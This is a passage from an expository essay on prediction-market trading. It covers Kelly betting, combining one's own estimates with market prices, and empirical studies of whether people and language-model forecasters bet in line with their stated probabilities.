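c/(1 − c) = [p/(1 − p)]^α × [q/(1 − q)]^β,

where c is the combined probability. With p = 0.60, q = 0.40, α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the result is 46%. It is important to fit the weights on races that played no part in building the original model, since a model always looks better on the data that shaped it, and α would come out too high.

In 1994, Benter reported significant profits from five years of betting. His own probabilities had made money by themselves, but starting from the public's odds and refining them was far more profitable, and he considered this his most important innovation. He said he won about $3 million in the 1990–91 season. The amount he bet was also growing, so the winnings don't measure exactly how much using the public's odds added.

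Few traders have a long record of similar events to fit. A simpler method is to stake only part of the Kelly bet, which many bettors do out of caution. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that this is the same as revising one's estimate towards the price. Suppose a trader stakes a fraction k of the Kelly bet:

f = k(p − q)/(1 − q).

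Let p′ = kp + (1 − k)q, a weighted average of her estimate and the price. Then p′ − q = k(p − q), so

f = (p′ − q)/(1 − q),

which is the full Kelly bet for someone who believes p′. With p = 0.60 and q = 0.40, a quarter of the Kelly bet is 8.3% of her wealth, and that is also the full Kelly bet for someone at 45%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also suggest setting k = t/(t + t′), where t is the number of independent observations behind the trader's estimate and t′ is the number she thinks are behind the market's. A trader who has studied 20 similar cases and thinks the market's estimate rests on 60 would use k = 0.25. The formula assumes that the two sets don't overlap. If the market's 60 cases include all of her 20, her cases add no information and k should be zero.

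She can also learn k from experience. In the method that Beygelzimer and colleagues propose, she treats herself and the market as two experts and shifts weight towards whichever has been doing better. She can picture this as dividing her money equally between two accounts, making full Kelly bets from one and leaving the other alone. k is the betting account's share of her money, so it starts at one half. If she buys YES at 40 cents with p = 0.60 and wins, the betting account grows by half and k rises to 0.60. If she loses, k falls to 0.40. However badly she forecasts, she can't lose more than half of what she started with.

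Many people should probably start with a lower k than that. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in ProbabilitySports, an online prediction contest, the simple average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7% of participants.

A weighted average, however, can never fall outside the two numbers that go into it. When the die trader and the market both gave 6 a 50% chance, any average would have been 50%, but the right answer was 83%. Benter's formula can produce an answer outside that range because its weights may add up to more than 1. An average is safer when the trader's estimate and the market price are based on mostly the same information.

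Investment managers use a related approach that Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed at Goldman Sachs around 1990. It starts from the expected returns that would make the market's current mix of assets the best one to hold, so an investor with no views of her own holds that mix. If she has views, she adds each one with a margin of error, and the method gives more weight to whichever source is more precise. If the market implies a return of 5% with a standard error of 2 points, and she expects 8% with a standard error of 4, the weights are 4 to 1 in the market's favor and the combined estimate is 5.6%.

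### If everyone copied the price

Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that in theory a rational trader facing other rational traders should set k to zero. But not everyone can do so at once, because the price in their model is an average of traders' estimates, each weighted by the trader's wealth times k. If every k is zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which doesn't determine a price.

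In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz describe a similar problem with the incentive to do research. If prices reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody would pay for research, because they could learn the same things from the price for free. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and somebody could profit by starting. They conclude that a market can reach equilibrium only if prices reveal some but not all of what informed traders know, so that those traders can earn back their costs.

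In their model, random variation in the supply of the asset prevents other people from reading the information straight off the price. The squared correlation between the price and the costly information is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where c is the cost of the research, a measures traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variation in the asset's payoff that research can predict divided by the variation that it can't. If research can predict half the variation, n is 1, and with ac = 0.05 the result is about 0.89. An uninformed trader then gets most of the benefit of the research for nothing, but some reward remains for those who pay. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise makes research more profitable, so more people do it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

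Milgrom and Stokey also ask how information could get into prices if informed people don't trade. They say that answering this would require a model of how prices form, and that their theorem would hold in any such model with rational expectations. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that rational expectations remove the need for such a model by assuming that everyone can already calculate the price. The objection seems fair. Grossman and Stiglitz's noisy market is a better guide to whether an hour of research is worth a trader's time.

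Copying the market price does harm when the trader has information that the price doesn't yet reflect. Suppose ten people each roll the die in private, one after another, and the first gets a 3 and moves the market to 50 cents. If the other nine trust the price over their own rolls and stay out, the price will still reflect only one roll, but newcomers may think it reflects ten. Betting cautiously can also make the price take longer to settle. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with fixed beliefs about a repeated event. When everyone made full Kelly bets, the better forecasters gained money and the price closely followed how often the event had happened. The price was still swinging after 150 rounds when everyone staked a fifth of that amount.

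A trader with no special knowledge doesn't need to invent an opinion, because the price is no worse if she stays out. Information is lost when people who have seen a 6 keep it to themselves.

### Revise first, then trade

Some forecasters deal with this by keeping two estimates. They write down the first, an independent impression, before looking at the price or anyone else's forecast. The second is a final estimate that takes those into account, and it is the only one that serves as p for trading.

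A trader who writes down her own estimate before looking at the price avoids counting the price twice. Suppose her research points to 60%, the price is 40 cents, and she thinks the two deserve equal weight, which gives a final estimate of 50%. If she sees the price before she finishes her research, it may pull her own estimate down to 50% without her noticing. Averaging that with the price gives 45%, which puts three-quarters of the weight on the price. If she records both numbers, she can also check later how much her own estimates added, as Benter's method requires.

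An analyst's impression, meaning their estimate before adjusting for the market price, is often the more useful number to share. If the price is 40% and ten analysts each think 60%, but they report figures that give the price four-fifths of the weight, they will all say 44%. A reader will conclude that they roughly agree with the market.

A coherent trader can look inconsistent if she keeps two estimates. She may tell a friend that her research points to 60% and then bet as if the chance were 50%. These figures don't conflict if the 60% leaves out the market price and the 50% takes it into account. But if she still believes 60% after considering the price, and values shares at 50%, one of the figures is wrong.

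A trader who has already revised her estimate toward the market price should not also shrink her bet out of respect for the market, because that discounts her own view twice. Suppose the price is 40 cents, and she revises her first impression of 60% to a final estimate of 50%. The Kelly formula then tells her to stake 17% of her wealth, which is also half the Kelly bet on her first impression. If she both revises to 50% and halves the stake, she bets only about 8%. She may still want a smaller bet for a separate reason, such as disliking large swings in her wealth.

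She has to go through the same steps each time the price moves. Suppose she has $1,000, an impression of 60% and k = 0.25, so she buys about 208 shares at 40 cents with a final estimate of 45%. The price then drops to 30 cents. If she has good reason to think the drop contains no information, her estimate stays at 45%, and under the Kelly formula she should hold about 700 shares. If she gives the new price the same weight as the old one, her estimate falls to 37.5% and she should hold about 350. If the drop makes her think the sellers know something important and she lowers her estimate to 30%, she should sell all her shares.

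## Do people's trades match the probabilities they report?

Exchanges record what people buy and sell but not what they believe. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked play-money traders for a probability with every order, and about five orders in six agreed with the reported probability. Researchers who study real-money markets seldom have such reports, so they usually infer traders' beliefs from prices, surveys or refusals to bet.

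### A stated probability with every order

The experiment took place during a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a U.S. intelligence research agency. A team called the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned 535 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to a prediction market, so the group was not limited to people who liked trading. They traded on 113 yes-or-no questions about world affairs, such as whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal before 2014. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

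Participants could see the six best bids and the six best asks, and they set their own prices. Before an order went through, they had to state the chance of the event on a scale from 0 to 100. They placed 46,168 orders, and about 37,000 of these were matched with a counterparty.

Order prices and stated beliefs had a correlation of 0.66. Dana and colleagues take this as a sign that people answered the question seriously, which seems fair. But the correlation is weak evidence about coherence, because someone who states 90% and buys at 40 cents lowers it without making any mistake.

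The sign of the edge is a better test. Dana and colleagues calculated the edge by subtracting the price from the stated probability for buy orders, and the stated probability from the price for sell orders. It was negative for 16% of orders, meaning those orders went against the trader's own estimate. Their example is a purchase at 65 by a trader who stated a probability of 45%.

The rate was 13% when traders opened a new position and 28% when they reversed an existing one. Dana and colleagues suggest that some of the reversals came from cautious traders who accepted a slightly poor price to lock in a profit. This can be coherent. The Kelly bettor who kept her estimate of 60% sold 194 of her 400 shares when the price rose to 55 cents because the holding had become too large for her, and that order would have had a negative margin of 5 cents. But caution alone would not lead her to sell all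 her shares below her own estimate, and the 28% includes people who sold all of theirs.

The explanation also doesn't apply to most of the negative margins. The rate was 28% for reversals, 13% for new positions and 16% overall, so about a fifth of the orders must have been reversals, and those would account for only about a third of the negative margins. The other two-thirds came from people opening new positions, who had no profit to protect.

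Careless answers could explain many of these negative margins. Suppose every order had a true edge of 10 points, and traders reported probabilities that differed from their real beliefs by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 16% of orders would then show a negative margin, even though nobody had traded against their beliefs. But reporting errors can also hide incoherent trades. Participants stated a probability while placing an order, and someone who had already decided to buy at 65 might well have typed 70 to make their answer consistent with the order.

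The rewards could also explain some of the odd orders. Anyone who traded on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card, regardless of how they did, so a person who had reached 24 could place one more order at almost any price and lose no real money. There was also a leaderboard, and a trader far down it near the end of the season might sensibly take a long shot at a poor price. A few people may have placed many of the odd orders, since the ten most active traders placed about a third of all orders.

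The 16% gives a shortfall of one point the same weight as a shortfall of twenty, and it includes trades that people had good reasons to make, so it does not measure how often people were incoherent. Some of the orders were probably plain mistakes, but the experiment cannot show how many.

### What the stated beliefs added to the price

Dana and colleagues also asked whether the stated beliefs could forecast events as well as the market did. They combined the beliefs using a method with settings from an earlier year of the tournament. The method kept only the most recent 20% of the beliefs, gave more weight to people with good records, and then moved the result away from 50%, for example from 70% to about 84%. The last step makes sense because each person's estimate leaves out much of what the others know.

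The table gives Brier scores on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5 and lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also moved away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the 0.210 forecast | 0.210 |

The simple average did worse than the price, and the fully processed beliefs did slightly better. They improved the score from 0.227 to 0.210, which the paper calls a 12% reduction but is actually about 7.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). An improvement of this size is like giving the right answer a 67.6% chance instead of 66.3%.

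The average of the price and the processed beliefs scored better than the price alone (p = 0.004), and did so on 85% of the questions. It had the same score as the beliefs alone, but its advantage over the price varied less from question to question.

This suggests that the reported beliefs contained information that the market price had missed. People may still have been trading in line with their beliefs, because an order consistent with a trader's belief only sets an upper or lower bound on her probability, while her report gives the exact number. The method also used forecasters' past accuracy, which affects a market price only as good forecasters make money and place larger orders.

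The beliefs improved forecasts most when the answer was a long time away or the spread was wide. By the paper's estimates, prices in a market with almost no spread were more accurate than beliefs in the last three months before the answer, but less accurate earlier. With a 10-cent spread, prices were more accurate only in about the last month and a half. Adding the beliefs attached to offers that nobody had accepted didn't improve the forecasts, which suggests that the information missing from prices wasn't in those offers.

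A 2019 correction to the paper changed one graph, which plots prices against combined beliefs. The journal documented the correction in a notice also titled *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2023). The original graph plotted both answers to every question, so the points above 50% mirrored those below. The corrected graph uses one answer per question and shows that prices were mostly higher than the combined beliefs. This isn't evidence that individuals paid more than they thought shares were worth, because the method of combining beliefs pushes low probabilities lower, turning an average belief of 30% into about 16%.

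A more serious objection is that nobody's pay depended on how well they traded. Dana and colleagues reply that people competed for status and that other play-money markets have forecast well. They also found that among participants who traded on at least 25 events, those with more accurate beliefs tended to earn more in the market, with a correlation of 0.55. This is good evidence that people were trying, but weaker evidence about how they would have traded their own savings, where a bad trade hurts more but fear, loyalty and tax also affect decisions.

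### Selling winners and keeping losers

The high rate of negative margins among reversals resembles the disposition effect. Hartzmark and Solomon (2012) looked for that effect in three seasons of prices for real-money contracts on American football games, traded on the online exchange Tradesports. Vogel (2014) reports in *Efficiency and the Disposition Effect in NFL Prediction Markets* that they compared the price of a team's contract during a game with how often teams in that situation won. Prices were too low for teams that were ahead and too high for teams that were behind.

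The disposition effect would produce this pattern. When a team takes the lead, people who own its shares hurry to sell at a profit, which holds the price down. People who own the other team's shares are reluctant to sell at a loss, which holds that price up.

But prices that are too low for likely winners and too high for likely losers are prices too close to 50 cents. Manski's model produces such prices when risk-neutral traders have widely spread opinions, even if nobody trades against their own estimate. Hartzmark and Solomon argue that neither poor liquidity nor non-financial motives seem to explain their findings. They also found that prices tended to reverse shortly after news and then drift in the direction of the news over a longer period, which a simple pull towards 50 cents would not predict. However, they had data only on prices and results, so they could not compare trades with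 the sellers' own probabilities.

They doubt the usual explanation, an exaggerated dislike of losses, because people who felt that way would have little reason to enter a market where the average bettor loses. They think cognitive dissonance fits better, with people avoiding the discomfort of admitting they made a bad purchase. If a bettor does this by convincing herself that the losing team will recover, her shares match her estimate, and the error is in the estimate. If she knows the team is finished but still won't sell at a price above her own estimate, her position contradicts that estimate.

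Other studies find the same tendency but disagree about whether it comes mainly from holding losers or selling winners. Borghesi (2014), in *The impact of the disposition effect on asset prices*, used scores during basketball games to project the two teams' combined final score, and found significant mispricing in Tradesports contracts on those games. In separate work on the football contracts, Borghesi found that prices were too high on average, especially after bad news, and suggested a shortage of sellers, which points to traders holding on to losing positions. Teschner (2013), in *Analysis of the Disposition Effect*, followed individual traders in a market on economic indices and found that the effect came almost entirely from how readily they cashed in gains.

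Teschner's evidence is more relevant because it shows what individuals did. But it doesn't show what they believed, so we can't tell whether a sale was a mistake or a sensible choice. The clearest sign of error is still bettors' response to Betfair's Cash-Out panel, which Brown and Yang measured.

### Betting on one's own side

Partisans and sports fans tend to bet on their own side. They may think it will win, or they may dislike betting against it. Their bets depart from their beliefs only in the second case.

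In *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (1992), Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues studied the Iowa market on the 1988 American presidential election. Its 192 traders, all from the University of Iowa, invested an average of about $25 each. Each share in a candidate paid $2.50 times that candidate's share of the vote, so traders needed to estimate the vote rather than the chance of winning. The researchers could see every order and who had placed it. They also surveyed traders about their politics and telephoned them after each debate.

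Forsythe and colleagues found substantial bias in how people traded. Age, sex and similar characteristics didn't seem to stop traders from trying to make money, but political preference affected what they bought and sold. Forsythe and colleagues attribute the bias to two habits known from psychology. People interpret news, such as a debate, in their own candidate's favour, and they overestimate how many others share their views. National surveys show how strong such habits can be. In 1988, 51.7% of people who planned to vote Democratic expected Michael Dukakis to win, compared with 5.8% of those who planned to vote Republican.

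Both habits distort beliefs. A Dukakis supporter who expects him to get 50% of the vote, and pays $1.20 for a share she thinks is worth $1.25, is trading in line with her estimate, even though the estimate is wrong. The Iowa study therefore gives good evidence that partisans misjudge elections, but much weaker evidence that they trade against their own judgement.

The market price was still accurate. On the eve of the election, it implied that George Bush would lead by 8.1% of the two-party vote, and he led by 7.9%. Final polls from six organisations put his lead at between 4.2% and 11.6%. Forsythe and colleagues attribute the market's accuracy to a minority of "marginal traders", who were relatively free of bias and regularly bought and sold close to the market price. If enough such people are willing to trade, the price can be accurate even when the average trader is biased.

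*Betting Your Favorite to Win* (Morewedge, Tang and Larrick, 2016) reports six studies in which people could bet against a presidential candidate or sports team they supported. In one test, more than 45% of college team fans refused a bet that cost them nothing and paid a real $5 if their team lost.

Such a bet is worth taking unless the fan is certain her team will win. A fan who gives her team a 70% chance of winning turns down an expected $1.50, and one who gives it 50% turns down $2.50. The bet would also pay her when her team lost, which could soften the disappointment. Optimism could explain the refusals only if nearly half of the fans were sure of victory, and Morewedge and colleagues found that neither optimism nor a general dislike of hedging accounted for them.

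*Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports no sign that people refused such bets because of superstition, fear of what others might do, or moral discomfort at profiting from suffering. Fans were quite willing to profit from the misery of a rival team's supporters. Comparing the bet to insurance didn't change their minds. The remaining explanation was that taking the money would threaten their identity by feeling like proof that they were not true fans. Larger payments made people less likely to refuse.

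This is the clearest case of choices that don't follow from probabilities alone, but it isn't necessarily incoherent. If betting against her team would make a fan feel $3 worse, she is right to turn down an expected gain of $1.50. Her sensitivity to the size of the payment fits this explanation. Refusing also leaves her with no position on which she expects to lose money. But an observer can't infer from her refusal how likely she thinks her team is to win.

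*The Price of Identity* (Donkor, Götte and colleagues, 2023) separates beliefs from loyalty by measuring both. According to UniDistance, a Swiss university, the researchers asked Kenyan and British football fans for probabilities during the 2021–22 Premier League season. The fans then placed bets with real rewards, some on their own team's matches and others on similar matches where they had no favourite.

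Fans overestimated their own team's chances by 10–18% and put 20% more of their betting budget on it than on neutral teams. The overestimate explained 30–44% of that extra money. The remaining 56–70% came from their reluctance to bet against their team, even when their own probabilities made that the better bet. They behaved as if money won when their team failed was worth 17–27% less than other winnings.

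Suppose a fan thinks her team has a 50% chance of failing to win, and a NO share costs 45 cents. By her own estimate, buying NO would earn her an average of 5 cents a share. But if she discounts the 55-cent gain by 20%, it is worth only 44 cents to her, less than the 45 cents she is equally likely to lose. So she doesn't buy, and anyone inferring her probability from her bets would think she is more confident in her team than she is.

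If political supporters resemble the football fans in these experiments, part of what looks like biased judgement in the Iowa partisans' trading is a refusal to bet on the other side. SIEPR, the economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that fans remained overoptimistic even when they saw professional odds, and that the discount rose as high as 47% for teams that were doing badly. Unlike the discount, which a fan can defend as a matter of taste, the overoptimism is an error.

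### Portfolios and forecasts

Beliefs still have a surprisingly weak effect in ordinary investing, where the stakes are much larger. For *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) surveyed clients of Vanguard, a large American investment company, every two months from February 2017 to June 2020. They matched 46,419 responses to the clients' accounts, which held $520,000 on average. Only about 2.5–4% of people answered when first invited, and they were older, richer and more active than those who didn't.

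One question asked what return the stock market would earn over the next year. People who expected a return one percentage point higher held only about 0.7 points more of their portfolio in shares. To judge whether that is too little, Giglio and colleagues use a standard formula from the economist Robert Merton:

share of wealth in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × variance of returns),

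where γ measures dislike of risk. A Kelly bettor has a γ of 1. For most people, experiments suggest something between 3 and 10. With γ = 4 and a standard deviation of 20% a year, each extra point of expected return should add 1/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 points, to the share held in stocks. An investor whose forecast rises from 5% to 8% should move about 19% of her wealth into shares. On average, people who differed by that much held only 2% more.

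Extreme caution can't explain the gap. A response of 0.7 would require a risk aversion (γ) of about 36, and people that cautious would hold almost no shares, but these investors had 67.5% of their portfolios in shares.

Badly measured beliefs explain some of it. If survey answers contain random errors, some people who report high expectations don't really hold them, so the link with portfolios looks weaker than it is. Giglio and colleagues had a second measure, because they also asked for the probabilities of various ranges of returns. Using both to correct for the errors raised the response from 0.69 to 1.18. With the correction in place, they compared different groups:

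| Investors | Extra points in shares per extra point of expected return |
|---|---|
| Trade less than 0.5% of portfolio a month | 0.74 |
| Trade more than 4% a month | 1.76 |
| Low confidence in their forecast | 0.81 |
| Extremely confident | 1.45 |
| Active, attentive, very confident, in a tax-advantaged account | 3.55 |

Tax matters because profits from selling shares in an ordinary account can be taxed. People who had both kinds of account followed their beliefs more closely in the tax-advantaged one (1.42 against 1.20). The estimate in the final row is fairly close to the formula and would match it if γ were about 7, but it is imprecise (95% range roughly 1 to 6). These investors may follow their beliefs closely or may hardly differ from everyone else.

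Most of this mismatch is in the size of positions, which depends on so much besides belief that it is poor evidence of incoherence. A position in the wrong direction would be stronger evidence. One response in ten predicted that shares would return −1% or less over the next year, and the average relationship between forecasts and holdings implies that someone who expected −1% still kept about 64% of her portfolio in shares. By her own forecast, cash would have done better. But she may have been thinking further ahead. Respondents expected shares to return 6.6% a year on average over ten years, and someone saving for retirement may see no point in selling, paying tax and buying back a year later.

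Some investors also want more than money from a portfolio. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues found in *Four Facts About ESG Beliefs and Investor Portfolios* that between mid-2021 and late 2022, clients expected investments chosen on environmental, social and governance grounds to earn 1.4% a year less than the market over ten years. Anyone who shared that view and bought them was, like the football fan, accepting a lower expected return in exchange for something else.

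Inattention seems to explain much of the remaining gap. When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, average expectations for the next year fell by more than four points. Under the formula with γ = 4, people would have moved about a quarter of their wealth out of shares, but they moved little. Throughout the survey, a change in someone's expectations did almost nothing to predict whether she would trade in the following months, but it did help predict what she would do if she traded. Among people who traded, a one-point rise in expectations went with an increase of 0.59 points in the share held in stocks, compared with 0.23 points when people who hadn't traded were included. Many of these portfolios didn't match their owners' current forecasts because the owners hadn't traded since their forecasts changed.

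## Do AI forecasters bet in line with their stated probabilities?

Researchers can ask a language model hundreds of related questions, each in a fresh session, so that no answer depends on an earlier one. An investor or a football fan would remember her earlier answers. Using fresh sessions makes it easier to study separately whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, whether its choices follow them, and whether accurate probabilities earn money.

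### Do the probabilities fit together?

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed each model 60 days of an unnamed company's stock returns, measured in standard deviations. The next day's return could fall below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or at 1 and above. These four ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1". Fifteen models gave a probability for each of the 14 events, in separate sessions, for 100 pairs of a stock and a date.

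Andrews and Sarkar then measured how incoherent the answers were by the largest profit an opponent could guarantee while trading at most one share in total, the same measure Dragonevskiy uses. They calculated this profit with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to limits.

In one of their examples, a model gave these probabilities:

| Next day's return | Stated probability |
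|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high by 0.0334. An opponent can buy a third of a share in each of the first two events for a total of 26.11 cents and sell a third of a share in the combined event for 27.22 cents. Whatever the return is, the payouts cancel, and the opponent keeps 1.11 cents. The smallest correction that makes the answers coherent moves each of the three probabilities by 1.11 percentage points.

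That set of answers was unusually bad for a good model. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, had an average guaranteed loss of 0.2 cents, the lowest of the fifteen models. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 19.9 cents, so making its answers coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores from only 0.197 to 0.216, but their rankings on the two measures were very similar (rank correlation 0.91). Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that was certain every share would rise by 150% tomorrow would be perfectly coherent. Some of the models also had training data from after the test dates, and a model that had memorized the results would do well on both measures. But memorization probably didn't contribute much, because answering 50% every time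 would score 0.25 and the best model only reached 0.197.

Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, such as a remark that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. Most of the notes made its answers less coherent. One of the worst was that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%, and notes of this kind could make incoherence ten times as large. A likely reason is that the same note came with all 14 questions. If it pulls the answers for an event and for its opposite towards 70%, the two will add up to more than 100%.

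Asking for all 14 probabilities at once removed almost all the incoherence. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. A trader who gets her prices from a model in separate sessions should therefore check them against each other before posting them.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, studied how models revise their probabilities. They gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and obtained a probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a second probability. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if the patient didn't. Bayes' rule then gives what the second probability should have been.

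The models usually ended up far from it. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Poor answers to the extra questions about likelihood could explain some of this gap. But they can't explain why, for every model except GPT-4o, the probability given after seeing all the measurements predicted the diagnosis worse than the one given after seeing only some.

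### Do choices follow the probabilities?

Pal and colleagues also ran a betting test. They asked the same models for probabilities on open Metaculus questions, then showed them the market's probability and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. In some runs the goal was to maximise expected money, and in others the expected logarithm of money, as a Kelly bettor does.

No model bet on the side that was underpriced according to its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. In the Good Judgment Project's market, 84% of orders agreed with the trader's stated probability, although those traders gave the probability while placing the order, which makes agreement easier. When the models were supposed to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, most of them placed bets that were further from the optimal ones than not betting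 at all would have been.

Most of the models could work out the right bet on a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic. A model also usually bet in the same direction under both goals, so the models weren't choosing sides at random. Perhaps some of them backed whichever outcome they thought more likely, whatever the price. Such a model would buy YES at 70 cents even if it put the probability of YES at 60%.

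Even if the model had revised its 60% after seeing the market price, paying 70 cents would be justified only if it had separate evidence, as the woman who rolled the loaded die in private did. A model that has read much the same news as everyone else seldom has such evidence.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simpler choice, whether to answer a question or decline. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four. Answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, but they kept answering even when the penalty was high. Applying a cut-off to their stated confidence would have greatly improved their scores.

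*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models' medical decisions without assuming which mistakes a model treats as worst. Suppose a model gives each of two patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than undiagnosed patients with the same stated probability, its decisions contain information that the probability leaves out.

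They found such information in all 16 combinations of four models and four diagnostic tasks. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict the illness reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 set to reason at length. They conclude that the discrepancy is small for the strongest models. These averages fit that conclusion, but only four models were tested and the margins of error overlap. No model was consistently best on a separate test of whether its probabilities were compatible with one another.

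Some of the missing information may have a harmless explanation. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate sessions, and a model can reach different views in different sessions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may therefore accurately report its view as 30% in one session but base its decision on a different view in the next.

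In their main experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 1,500 cases and collected 16 answers per model on each case. The cases concerned kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. Some answers were probabilities and others were decisions, such as whether to take a bet that won two points if a patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. That bet is worth taking if the probability of illness is above one third. Other questions posed the same choice as an instruction to act if the probability was above one third, or as a rule that missing an illness was twice as bad as a false alarm.

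They then checked whether a single number for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the held-back answers. For highly capable models, this number ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, but it did much less well for weaker models. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

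A model that takes the two-to-one bet only when its probability is above 60% is predictable, but it bets badly because it turns down many bets that would be profitable on average by its own probabilities. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the probability at which models began to act with the probability the instructions called for. Of the three models they illustrate, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed probability. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet, which could be a mistake or a dislike of risk.

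Given these results, stronger models probably follow their stated probabilities more closely, but not all the evidence agrees. Smolin and Wilder's study is the best support because it covers many decisions and a wide range of models. The medical study supports the same conclusion less firmly, and it isn't fully independent because Wilder worked on both. Pal and colleagues found some of the worst betting in GPT-4o and its smaller version, which were among the stronger models they tested but are now old.

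The betting tests also differed in where the odds came from, which may matter. Smolin and Wilder put the odds in the instructions. Pal and colleagues took them from a crowd that disagreed with the model, so the model had to decide how much weight to give the crowd as well as how to bet. A newer model might bet well when the instructions set the odds and still struggle when it also has to weigh the crowd's view.

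### When does accuracy become profit?

A forecaster that always bets in the direction its own estimates imply can still lose money, because it may bet most heavily where its estimates are worst. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades. Several of the models forecast better than the market, but all of them lost money.

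They give an example with three possible outcomes, called A, B and C here:

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | $0.80 | 10% |
| B | 32% | $0.10 | 10% |
| C | 4% | $0.10 | 80% |

Both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly closer to the truth. Its squared errors add up to 0.918 and the market's to 0.980. With several outcomes, the Kelly formula divides a bettor's wealth in proportion to her probabilities. For every dollar, she spends 64 cents on A, 32 on B and 4 on C, which buys 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 shares. On average these pay

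0.10 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 3.2 + 0.80 × 0.4 = $0.72,

so she loses 28 cents.

One share in each outcome always pays a dollar in total, so it is equivalent to holding a dollar in cash. Compared with that, she is short 0.2 shares of A and 0.6 of C, and holds an extra 2.2 of B. She was right that A was overpriced and wrong that C was, but her bet against C is three times as large because Kelly bets depend on the ratio of the forecast to the price. That ratio is 0.8 for A (64% against 80 cents) and 0.4 for C (4% against 10 cents).

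Gu and colleagues propose making the number of shares proportional to p − q instead. If the trader uses twice the difference, she sells 0.32 shares of A, buys 0.44 of B and sells 0.12 of C, and her expected profit is 14 cents. Her larger sale is now of A, which she was right to bet against.

For a YES contract, a line of algebra shows why this rule works. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The profit on 2(p − q) shares is

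2(p − q)(y − q) = [(y − q)² − (y − p)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the market's squared error minus the trader's, and the last term can't be negative. So if she uses the rule on many events and her average Brier score is lower than the market's, she must make money overall, before trading costs.

For one yes-or-no event, the size of the bet doesn't affect whether the expected profit is positive. If a forecaster's probability is closer to the true probability than the price is, both probabilities are on the same side of the price, so even a Kelly bet has a positive expected profit. Losses like the one in the example can occur only with at least three outcomes, or with several events and stakes of different sizes.

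Gu and colleagues prove that, for a given scoring rule, essentially no other betting rule offers the same guarantee. For forecasts close to the price, the only possible changes are to multiply all the bets by a constant or to add an equal number of shares in every outcome. Other scoring rules lead to different bets. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the number of shares is proportional to ln p − ln q.

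The formula also shows how an inaccurate forecaster can make money. Suppose the true chance is 60%, the price is 50 cents and the forecast is 90%. The forecast is further from the truth than the price is, which costs the trader 8 cents in the first part of the formula. Its distance from the price adds 16 cents, so she expects to make 8 cents on 0.8 shares. She correctly judged that YES was underpriced but overestimated by how much. With an automated market maker based on the same scoring rule, she would not gain the extra 16 cents, because pushing the price to 90 cents would cost her exactly that much.

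The rule Gu and colleagues propose sets only the relative sizes of her bets, so she still has to decide how much of her wealth to risk in total. If she repeatedly made the full Kelly bet on a forecast as inflated as this one, her wealth would shrink by about a quarter per bet in the long run.

### Tests with AI forecasts

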